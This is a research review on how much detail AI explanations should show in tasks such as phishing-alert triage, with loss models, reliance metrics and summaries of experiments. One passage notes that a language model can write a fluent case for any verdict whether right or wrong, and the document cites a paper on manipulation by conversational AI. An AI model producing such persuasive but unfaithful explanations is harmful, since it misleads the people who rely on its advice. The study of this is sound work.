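If a system is right on 80% of its phishing verdicts, the odds that any one verdict is right are 4 to 1. If the line about a new domain appears with 60% of the right verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones, seeing it leaves those odds unchanged. If it appears with 60% of the right verdicts but only 15% of the wrong ones, seeing it raises the odds to 16 to 1, a 94% chance that the verdict is right, and not seeing it lowers the chance from 80% to 65%. A second line that always accompanies the first, such as the exact minute of registration, makes the explanation longer without changing either figure.

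Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a stricter result about a perfectly rational person who knows how the facts of a case, the model's prediction and the true answer tend to go together. If she already has the facts and the prediction, an explanation that software derives entirely from them cannot improve her decisions, because it only repeats or rearranges what she knows. Real people do benefit, because they cannot extract everything from raw data and an explanation can make the data easier to use. The registration record may do more than make data easier to use. If the analyst did not already have the domain's age, the record gives her new information, which the proof does not cover.

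Guo and colleagues also tested different amounts of explanation, using between one and five of a model's most important internal features to judge whether its training data had included toxic comments. The value of the explanations to an ideal decision-maker rose up to three features and then levelled off, but a language model that stood in for human judges kept improving. Its accuracy was two percentage points higher with three features than with no explanation, three points higher with four features, and four points higher with five. Extra detail may therefore help an imperfect reader even when it is redundant for an ideal one. But a language model does not get tired or bored, so this experiment cannot show where a person would start to lose track.

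They disagree with Fok and Weld about verification. A note that the phishing system is right on only 65% of supplier invoices does not verify today's verdict, but it can prompt the analyst to use her own knowledge of the supplier. This objection seems logically sound to me, and it implies that some of the most useful explanations may be very short.

An explanation that is unfaithful to the model may well fail the test. If a language model writes a fluent case for whatever verdict another system has reached, the text will look much the same whether the verdict is right or wrong. A faithful explanation can expose bad reasoning, as when a lung-cancer classifier highlights a spot outside the lung. But Fok and Weld point out that a model can be wrong for a credible reason. For example, it might wrongly flag a supplier's genuine new domain because the domain is three days old. Fok and Weld add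 that an unfaithful explanation can still help if it lets the person check the answer, for instance by pointing to the right record.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a dilemma in which deep explanations of a complex model are faithful but overload users, while superficial ones are easy to follow but misrepresent the model. If so, adding detail makes an explanation more accurate as well as longer. The dilemma is weaker for evidence about the case itself, such as a domain's registration date, which is short, clear and true. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) supports a focus on such evidence. Its explanations took account of what the data implied about the true answer as well as the AI's prediction, and they led to better performance than an existing method did.

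### A simple model of the phishing alert

The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It adds up the expected cost of one alert:

Loss = q(1 − c)M + (1 − q)rF + wt

- *q* is the AI's error rate.
- *c* is the chance that the analyst catches an error, and *r* the chance that she rejects right advice.
- *M* is the cost of accepting wrong advice, and *F* the cost of rejecting right advice.
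- *t* is the reading time in minutes, and *w* the cost of a minute.

The three terms are the losses from over-reliance, under-reliance and delay. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20% of alerts (q = 0.2) and F is 10. In triage, M is 50, because later checks will stop some of the damage, and each minute of delay adds a loss of 2, because other alerts are waiting. In an investigation, M is 200 and each minute adds 0.2. Analysts in both roles read at the same speed and catch the same share of errors. That share falls slightly at level 3, assuming that factor weights distract people from the evidence.

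| Level | Errors caught (c) | Right advice rejected (r) | Minutes (t) | Triage loss | Investigation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: verdict only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 | 9.20 | 33.20 |
| 1: one-line reason | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.5 | **6.64** | 20.74 |
| 2: timeline and evidence | 0.60 | 0.06 | 2 | 8.48 | **16.88** |
| 3: weights and model information | 0.55 | 0.08 | 6 | 17.14 | 19.84 |

For triage at level 1, missed errors cost 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5, rejected correct advice costs 0.8 × 0.08 × 10 = 0.64, and half a minute costs 1. The total of 6.64 is the lowest in the column. Level 2 is best for investigation. The best level differs between the two roles even though explanations affect their judgement identically, so such a difference would not prove that senior analysts understand more or think differently.

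Moving up a level is worthwhile when the benefit of better decisions outweighs the burden of extra reading. In triage, going from level 1 to level 2 gains 1.16 from better decisions and loses 3 to reading time. In the investigation, it gains 4.16 and loses 0.3. An intermediate level is best when the early steps are worthwhile and the later ones are not, either because the gains shrink while the reading time grows or because the extra detail makes judgement worse.

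The two roles differ in both the stakes and the value of time, and changing either factor alone would move the triage analyst's best level to 2. If M stays at 50, level 2 is better than level 1 once a minute is worth less than about 0.77. Level 2 is also best if M rises to 200 and a minute is still worth 2. A Tier-1 analyst might therefore do best with the timeline on a quiet night, or when the alert concerns the finance director's account.

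### Changing the assumptions

The investigator's best level depends on the assumption that level 3 distracts people. If it instead helped them catch 70% of errors, and time added nothing to the loss, the loss would be 12.64 at level 3 and 16.48 at level 2, so the maximum level would be best. Level 3 would still have the lower loss with the original time penalty, at 13.84 against 16.88. An expert who knows how to read factor weights might benefit from level 3 in this way. For triage, level 1 would still be best, because six minutes of reading adds 12 to the loss.

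Explaining routine alerts is less useful when the AI is more accurate. If the error rate falls to 2%, triage losses are nearly equal, at 2.27 for level 0 and 2.28 for level 1, because the analyst has few errors left to catch but still spends half a minute reading each reason. An experiment would need a very large number of alerts to detect a difference this small.

The table's figures also hold only if people read the explanations they are shown. A triage analyst might skim a level 3 explanation for half a minute and take its length as a sign of competence. If she then caught only 10% of errors and rejected 5% of right advice, her loss would be 10.4, which is worse than with no explanation. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right that people check more when mistakes matter more, investigators would also catch more errors than triage analysts using the same screen.

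Progressive disclosure changes the problem because analysts can stop reading. An analyst who always knew when to stop would lose nothing from having more detail available. Too much detail does harm when people have to read through all of it, when it hides the useful line, or when people misjudge what is worth opening. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends layered displays that also filter information by relevance. This addresses the first two problems, but people can still misjudge what to open.

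### Calibrated trust and the lowest loss

The explanation level with the best-calibrated trust is not necessarily the one with the lowest loss. The share of verdicts that analysts accept is a rough measure of their trust. The system is right 80% of the time, so overall trust is best calibrated when acceptance is close to 80%. In the model, analysts accept 84.0% of verdicts at level 0, 83.6% at level 1, 83.2% at level 2 and 82.6% at level 3, so level 3 is the best calibrated by this measure.

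The best level is different for calibration from case to case. At level 0, analysts accept 85% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones, a gap of five percentage points. The gap is 42 points at level 1, 54 at level 2 and 47 at level 3, so level 2 is best by this measure. But triage loss is lowest at level 1. If a centre chose level 2 for triage because it had the largest gap, its loss would be 8.48 per alert instead of 6.64, because the benefit of better judgement would be smaller than the loss from another minute and a half of reading.

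People might report the most trust at yet another level of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found that people liked and trusted the AI designs that reduced over-reliance less than the other designs.

Even perfect discrimination does not guarantee a right answer. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake sorting images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know whether it is right, and they solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%, so Avery gets 82% of the answers right and Blake 55%. Similarly, a junior analyst and a senior one could both reject the same wrong phishing verdict, but only the senior analyst might work out what had really happened. The loss model counts both rejections as successes, so it probably overstates how much a good explanation helps junior analysts.

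## How calibrated trust, over-reliance and delay are measured

To apply the loss model to real analysts, a researcher needs to know how often the analysts catch errors, how often they reject correct advice and how long they take at each level of explanation detail. There is no standard way to measure these. Raees and Papangelis found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed, and the same behaviour can score better on one measure and worse on another.

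### Trust questionnaires

A trust questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with several statements about a system, and the researcher averages their answers. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", each rated from 1 to 7.

Trust ratings predict behaviour to some extent. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

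Across the two tasks, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. But these correlations use average behaviour at each trust level, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a weaker correlation of 0.43 between people's ratings of their own reliance and how often they followed advice. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

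A trust score alone, like the Trust-Explainability curve, cannot show whether trust is calibrated. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract and weak in their main text. Weak is the better description, since the correlation corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

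Suppose an explanation raises people's estimate of a system's accuracy from 70% to 80%. Their calibration has improved if the system is right 95% of the time, but worsened if the system is right 60% of the time. The correlation between explanation and trust could be the same in both cases.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) compared people's trust in an AI system with the system's performance. They showed each of 418 people in the UK 15 predictions from a system that classifies skin lesions. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced the system. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The researchers then measured how far these ratings were from the system's performance on the cases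 each person had seen.

Participants received different introductions to the system and different sets of 15 cases. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions in the introduction made little difference. A warning that blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction affected calibration in some analyses, compared with the shortest introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust was calibrated, while the introductions added only about 3%.

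Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but some of the 31% probably results from how calibration is calculated. People who rate every prediction at 70 will be well calibrated on a set where the system is right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on a set where it is right half the time, even if they notice no difference in quality. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Participants did not see the true diagnoses, which may be why their calibration showed no sign of improving with experience.

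### Agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance

Behavioural measures start from which AI recommendations people accept and reject. In an invented example, analysts judge 100 alerts, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 80. With a short explanation (level A), the analysts accept 72 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones. With a longer explanation (level B), they accept 78 right ones and 14 wrong ones.

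| Measure | Calculation | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Accepted ÷ all recommendations | 80% | 92% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong accepted ÷ all wrong | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance | Right rejected ÷ all right | 8/80 = 10% | 2/80 = 2.5% |
| Final accuracy | (Right accepted + wrong rejected) ÷ all | 84% | 84% |

Agreement rises by 12 percentage points, which a vendor might present as a gain in trust. Like the trust measure in the CORTEX pilot, agreement can rise because analysts judge better or because they defer more. With the longer explanation, analysts accept six more right recommendations and six more wrong ones, so accuracy does not change. Only separate error rates for right and wrong recommendations show this shift.

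These rates also depend on how each decision turned out. If the system is right on 95% of ordinary mail and nothing about an email looks odd, accepting the verdict is the best choice, but it counts as over-reliance if the verdict turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer to grade the strategy by whether the AI or the person was more likely to be right.

### Measures that use a first answer

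An analyst who accepts a wrong verdict may have been misled by it, or may have been about to make the same mistake alone. To separate the two, Schemmer and colleagues ask people for an answer before showing the advice and let them revise it afterwards. They then calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* = switches from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
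- *Relative self-reliance* = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose that in the 100-alert example, the analysts' first answers match the AI's on 65 alerts, and that the analysts always keep their answers when they match. Of these 65 shared answers, 60 are right and 5 are wrong. On the other 35 alerts, the AI is right 20 times and the analysts are right 15 times.

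| Measure | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate (switches ÷ disagreements) | 15/35 = 43% | 27/35 = 77% |
| Relative AI reliance | 12/20 = 60% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Relative self-reliance | 12/15 = 80% | 6/15 = 40% |

Definitions of over-reliance differ too. At level A, analysts accept 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 40%. Srinivasan and Thomason count only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, which gives 3 out of 15, or 20%. Raees and Papangelis print a formula that divides those three cases by all 35 disagreements, which gives 9%. A reader comparing these figures across three papers might think one system misled people four times as often as another.

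Measures based on disagreement also leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. In a security operations centre, for example, an analyst and the AI might both consider an attack harmless. If a better explanation prompted the analyst to look again and catch the attack, relative self-reliance would not change.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them also saw which words had most influenced the AI. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance changed little, from 72% to 69%. Average reported trust was almost the same in both groups, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

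The researchers interpret the 72% as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, but it could also mean that they rarely changed their minds. Without highlighting, they switched to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. With highlighting, the figures were 39% and 31%. The wider gap is encouraging. Only the rise in switching to right advice was statistically significant, but that does not establish that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

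### Discrimination and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish right from wrong advice from how willing they are to accept advice in general. Let *H* be the share of right recommendations they accept and *F* the share of wrong ones they accept. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. Then:

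d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often scores zero. The criterion, *c*, measures caution, and lower values mean people accept advice more readily. *d′* is 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 at level A and 1.96 − 0.52 = 1.44 at level B. The criterion falls much further, from −0.51 to −1.24, so the longer explanation mainly makes people more willing to accept advice.

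The small fall in *d′* could easily be chance. With only 20 wrong recommendations at each level, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5. Rates of 0% or 100% make *z* infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to checking AI-assisted work, recommends the usual correction of adding half a case to each count and one to each total.

The same paper gives a formula for how cautious a person should be. In a simplified form, an analyst should reject a recommendation when the signs in front of her are at least β times as likely with wrong advice as with right advice:

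β = (chance the advice is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (cost of rejecting right advice ÷ cost of accepting wrong advice)

If the two mistakes are equally serious, β is 4 in the example, which gives a criterion of about −0.9. People are then slightly too suspicious at level A and slightly too accepting at level B, which is why their accuracy is the same at both levels. With the triage losses from the loss model, 50 for accepting wrong advice and 10 for rejecting right advice, β falls to 0.8. Analysts should then reject advice far more readily than they do at either level.

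Discrimination in real tasks can be much weaker than in the example. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions in tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's first answers, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, a *d′* of only about 0.4. The comparable figures in the example are 1.09 at level A and 1.03 at level B, which cover only the 35 disagreements. The 1.53 above covers all 100 alerts, so it also credits analysts with knowing the answer themselves.

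The pattern in the example also occurs in practice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart. By contrast, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which three interventions meant to make people more careful reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

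### Stated probabilities

Researchers can also ask people how likely the AI is to be right on each case. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A *calibration curve* groups people's answers by the probability they gave that the AI was right, then plots how often it was right in each group. Calibration is perfect when the two figures match in every group, so that the AI was right in 70% of the cases where people said 70%, for example.

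In a hypothetical example, three analysts estimate the probability that each of the same 100 AI recommendations is right, and 80 of them are. The first analyst states 80% every time. Her calibration is perfect and her score is 0.16, but her answers cannot help anyone decide which recommendations to check. The second states 90% for a group of 80 recommendations and 40% for the other 20, which matches how often the AI is right in each group. His calibration is also perfect, and his score is 0.12. The third finds the same two groups but states 100% for the first and 0% for the second. She scores 0.16, the same as the first analyst, even though she separates strong recommendations from weak ones.

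Studies should therefore report the curve alongside the score, and plotting the curve requires many answers in each group. The method also assumes that people can report a probability separately from a general feeling of trust. In Ventura and colleagues' study, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants may have given nearly the same answer three times. People who judge the probability well may still make poor decisions, because workload also affects what they accept.

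### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, ask how much of the possible benefit of combining a person with an AI is lost, and why. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, then chooses between the two answers. Their method uses four scores:

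- *R₀* is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher.
- *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- *Rₘ* is the ideal decision-maker's score if it has to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as real people did.
- *B* is real people's score.

The two losses are:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

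In the 100-alert example, the AI alone gets 80 right and the analysts' first answers get 75 right, so *R₀* is 80. Both answers are wrong on five alerts, so an ideal decision-maker who resolved every disagreement correctly would score 95, which is *R*. At level A, analysts follow the AI in 15 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also followed it in 15, but only where it was right, would score 90, which is *Rₘ*. The analysts score 84, so the reliance loss is (95 − 90)/(95 − 80), or 33%, and the discrimination loss is (90 − 84)/(95 − 80), or 40%. At level B, *Rₘ* is 88, and the losses are 47% and 27%.

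Although *d′* is no better at level B, discrimination loss is lower because people who accept almost every recommendation have few choices left to get wrong. Someone who accepted every recommendation unread would have a discrimination loss of zero, so a low discrimination loss is a good result only when reliance loss is also low.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations led to over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the drop came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not fix. In a second experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little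 by adding their answers to the AI's, so no explanation could have made the combination much better than the AI alone.

The method's weak point is *R*, because real alerts are rarely identical and there is no direct way to know how well anyone could have told them apart. The 95 above is an upper limit because it assumes that every error was detectable. Guo and colleagues get a lower estimate by grouping similar cases. Their discrimination loss also combines two mistakes, misjudging the AI and misjudging oneself, which may need different explanations.

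### Delay

Average decision times are enough to calculate delay, but reading time is harder to measure. Software can record how long a panel stays open, but the analyst may be reading a log in another window. A few extreme cases can also skew an average, like the event at Sandia that stayed open for almost a day, so a study should report medians as well.

Total decision time does not show how people used that time. Srinivasan and Thomason added ten seconds to some decisions. When trust was high, they showed the recommendation and made people wait before answering, which reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, they displayed a message that the AI was thinking before they showed the recommendation, which did not reduce inappropriate reliance. People had a recommendation to think about only during the first delay. In their explanation experiments, they made people wait 15 seconds after the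 advice appeared, to encourage reading, so part of the effect of those explanations could have come from the pause.

Researchers should also measure decision time separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and an explanation adds an average of 30 seconds per alert. It might add 30 seconds to every alert, or 10 seconds when the AI is right and 110 when it is wrong. The second pattern suggests that the explanation helps people notice when something needs checking, and most of the added time goes to alerts where checking may prevent an error.

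In a busy centre, the delay for one alert also holds up the alerts behind it. In the simplest queueing model, with one analyst and random arrival and handling times, the average time from an alert's arrival to its decision is:

T = s ÷ (1 − as)

Here *s* is the average handling time in minutes and *a* is the number of arrivals per minute. With ten alerts an hour and four minutes each, *T* is 12 minutes. If a longer explanation raises the handling time to five minutes, *T* rises to 30. At six minutes, the analyst can't keep up and the queue grows without limit. An experiment that presents one alert at a time would record one minute of added delay, when the added delay in the centre would be 18 minutes. It would also make the loss model's fixed penalty per minute look more realistic than it is, because an extra minute of handling adds far more delay when the analyst is already close to capacity.

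People also usually make fewer mistakes when they work more slowly. If analysts are more accurate with a long explanation but take twice as long, they might have done as well with a short explanation and the same amount of time. A researcher can test this by giving every group the same deadline, or by measuring accuracy at several deadlines for each level of detail.

### Combining the measures into one score

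A single score makes explanations easy to rank, but the ranking depends on how the score weighs different mistakes. Accuracy weighs them equally, so levels A and B tie at 84%. Adding speed to the score can make the ranking more misleading. If decisions take 60 seconds at level A and 45 at level B, analysts make 0.84 correct decisions a minute at level A and 1.12 at level B. Level B then scores a third higher, although analysts accept six more wrong recommendations per hundred alerts at level B than at level A.

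With the triage costs of 50 for accepting wrong advice and 10 for rejecting right advice, mistakes cost 480 per hundred alerts at level A and 720 at level B. Swapping the two costs would leave the total at 480 for level A but reduce it to 240 for level B. A centre can repeat this calculation with its own costs if a study publishes both error rates and the decision times, but it cannot recover those figures from a combined score.

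## Experiments that vary how much a predictive model explains

An experiment can show that an intermediate amount of explanation leads to the best reliance only if it compares at least three amounts and records what people do with right and wrong advice. Few experiments do both. Those below mostly tested members of the public, who priced apartments, ordered bread or solved mazes with help from a real or simulated model. Researchers can recruit hundreds of such people, which is rarely possible with security analysts, but online volunteers have no queue of alerts and little to lose from a mistake.

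### Showing more of a model that prices apartments

In the largest project, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used two features (number of bathrooms and floor area), and another used eight. Some participants saw a "clear" model with its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw a "black box" that gave only the prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

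The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, and people with the clear two-feature model guessed most accurately. They all then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. On ordinary apartments, copying the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average. Yet people with the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. They reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

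The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people with a black box. The second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels for 750 new participants, gave the same result.

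Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload: people busy with the weights might not notice the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

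Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people with clear models were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

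The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation more directly. Some of its 800 participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't see the message, those with the clear model again corrected it less, but the difference was not significant among those who did.

This result is consistent with information overload but does not prove it. Such a blunt warning might also sway people who had noticed the layout but trusted the model anyway because they understood it. The fourth experiment also used only the two-feature model, so showing two weights was enough to cause the harm. Two weights are not much to read, which suggests that they distracted people from the apartment rather than overloading them. The loss model assumed a similar distraction from factor weights at level 3.

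The presentations can be roughly ranked by how much they explain, from no weights to two to eight. In the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights were worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from its good advice and made the least accurate estimates on ordinary apartments. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, but it appeared in both experiments. Estimates were about as accurate with two visible weights as with none.

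### Three levels of transparency and a hump in trust

Kizilcec did find a hump in an earlier and much smaller study, *How Much Information?* (2016), but in trust ratings. In that study, 103 learners on an online course graded one another's essays, and software adjusted the grades to allow for harsh and lenient graders. Some learners saw only their final grade. A second group also saw a paragraph about the adjustment, and a third saw that paragraph plus each grade they had received and how the software had changed it. Everyone then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

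The amount of information had no significant effect across all learners. Kizilcec found a pattern only after separating out those whose grade was more than two points below the grade they had given themselves.

| Average trust score | Grade only | With the procedure | With the procedure and individual grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

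Disappointed learners trusted the system most at the middle level, where the other learners trusted it least, although Kizilcec treats the other learners' scores as unaffected by transparency. The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the published tests compare disappointed learners with the others at each level, not the middle level with its neighbours. If 15 to 20 disappointed learners saw each version, as the published figures suggest, the 0.70 rise in their trust up to the middle level has a standard error of about 0.4 and could be due to chance. The 0.95 fall after the middle level is somewhat less likely to be.

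Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much". But the versions differed in more than length. The middle version described a procedure meant to make grades fair, while the longest also showed the grades that individual classmates had given the essay. Kizilcec suggested that these grades confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. They might also have given some learners good reason for doubt, for example if their classmates disagreed widely. Nobody had to accept or reject advice, so the study cannot show whether the lower trust was a mistake.

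Later studies have not found a general peak at middle levels of explanation. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) tested software that detects emotions and found that transparency made some people think the software was more accurate and others think it was less accurate. Averaging across these users could hide both reactions.

*Why should I trust you?* (Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, 2025) compared low-detail and high-detail explanations in two experiments on AI recommendations for consumer services. Consumers given more detail felt that they understood the service better and felt more assured about it, and these feelings were associated with greater trust and intention to buy. The gain in perceived understanding was smaller when consumers had to request the explanation. The researchers attribute this to information load, though some consumers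 may not have opened the explanation. The experiments tested only two levels of detail and measured perceptions and intentions, not how people responded to wrong advice.

### Fuller explanations and less use of good advice

An earlier experiment on stock ordering comes closer to what is needed, because it compared several explanations and recorded behaviour. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked people to run an imaginary bread shop. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose how many loaves to order, saw an algorithm's suggestion, and then kept their own number or took the algorithm's. Some groups received an explanation of why the algorithm made its suggestions, how it calculated them, or both.

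| Explanation | Suggestions adopted | Reported trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |

The algorithm earned more than 557 of the 609 participants, so people who ignored it usually lost money. Participants who got the fullest explanation adopted the fewest suggestions, but they reported no less trust than those who got no explanation. The researchers attribute the low adoption to overconfidence. They concluded from participants' comments that people who had seen the calculation thought they could do it better themselves.

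Adoption was 45.2% with no explanation, 46.5% with "why" and 35.7% with both "why" and "how". The initial rise is well within chance (p = 0.76), so adoption was again flat at first and then fell as explanation increased. The kind of information may again matter more than the amount, since "how" alone also appeared to reduce adoption. More explanation made people reject good advice here, whereas in the apartment experiments visible weights made people accept a bad prediction.

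### Explanations that expose the error

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory that people check advice when checking takes little effort. They used explanations that show directly whether a piece of advice is right, which a regression weight or an ordering rule does not. Across five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI predicted which of four exits led out of a maze, usually with 80% accuracy. Its explanation was the route to that exit, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

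In the first study, one group saw the route highlighted on the maze and another saw only the AI's answer. Highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. The second study gave the route in words (left, up, right, up), so people had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong answers with the written route than with the highlighted one, and about as many as with no explanation. Both formats contained the same steps, so the difference came from the effort of checking them.

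A third, exploratory study added two designs for the largest maze. In one, the highlighted route stopped at the wall, and in the other it continued past the wall in blue. Nobody who saw the blue design accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it. Over-reliance was no higher with the shortened route than with the full one, because the missing part was of no use once the error was visible.

The last two studies looked at motivation. People accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. They were also willing to give up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder, or when the route was highlighted instead of written out. This supports the theory, but the studies varied format, ease of checking and pay rather than the amount of explanation. Even the third study's five conditions do not run from less explanation to more.

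*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by conversational AI, describes an experiment with mazes that did compare amounts of explanation. People relied on wrong answers less when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw all of it. So when an explanation helps people check an answer, it may be best to show the whole explanation. But mazes are an unusually favourable case, because a route through a wall is an obvious mistake, and few wrong phishing verdicts come with such a clear sign of error.

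### Getting people to look

An explanation that exposes the error does not help someone who does not read it. In earlier work, Buçinca and colleagues varied how people reached an explanation while keeping its content the same. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed the carbohydrates saved and the similarity of flavour as figures.

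Two groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. A third group had no AI. Of the other three groups, one had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation, one had to make its own choice first, and one had to wait 30 seconds. These three requirements are *cognitive forcing functions*, which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. Taken together, they reduced over-reliance compared with the two immediate displays, but did not eliminate it.

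People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its display by customer rating would tend to pick one that let more errors through. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing designs also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right, and on average they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. *AI Watchdog* describes later work in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

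The click-to-open design is also relevant to progressive disclosure. If analysts made better decisions with CORTEX than with a full display, the pause before opening the detail might have caused the improvement, and the shorter first screen might have had no effect.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare explanation formats and found that participants read little of the explanations. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Some saw only the suggestion. Others also saw which facts had influenced the AI, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

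In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people tested missed it. They had little reason to read closely, because the case was the easiest one and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. In general, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. Reading quickly may therefore be sensible when the AI agrees, but it means people miss the errors they share with the AI.

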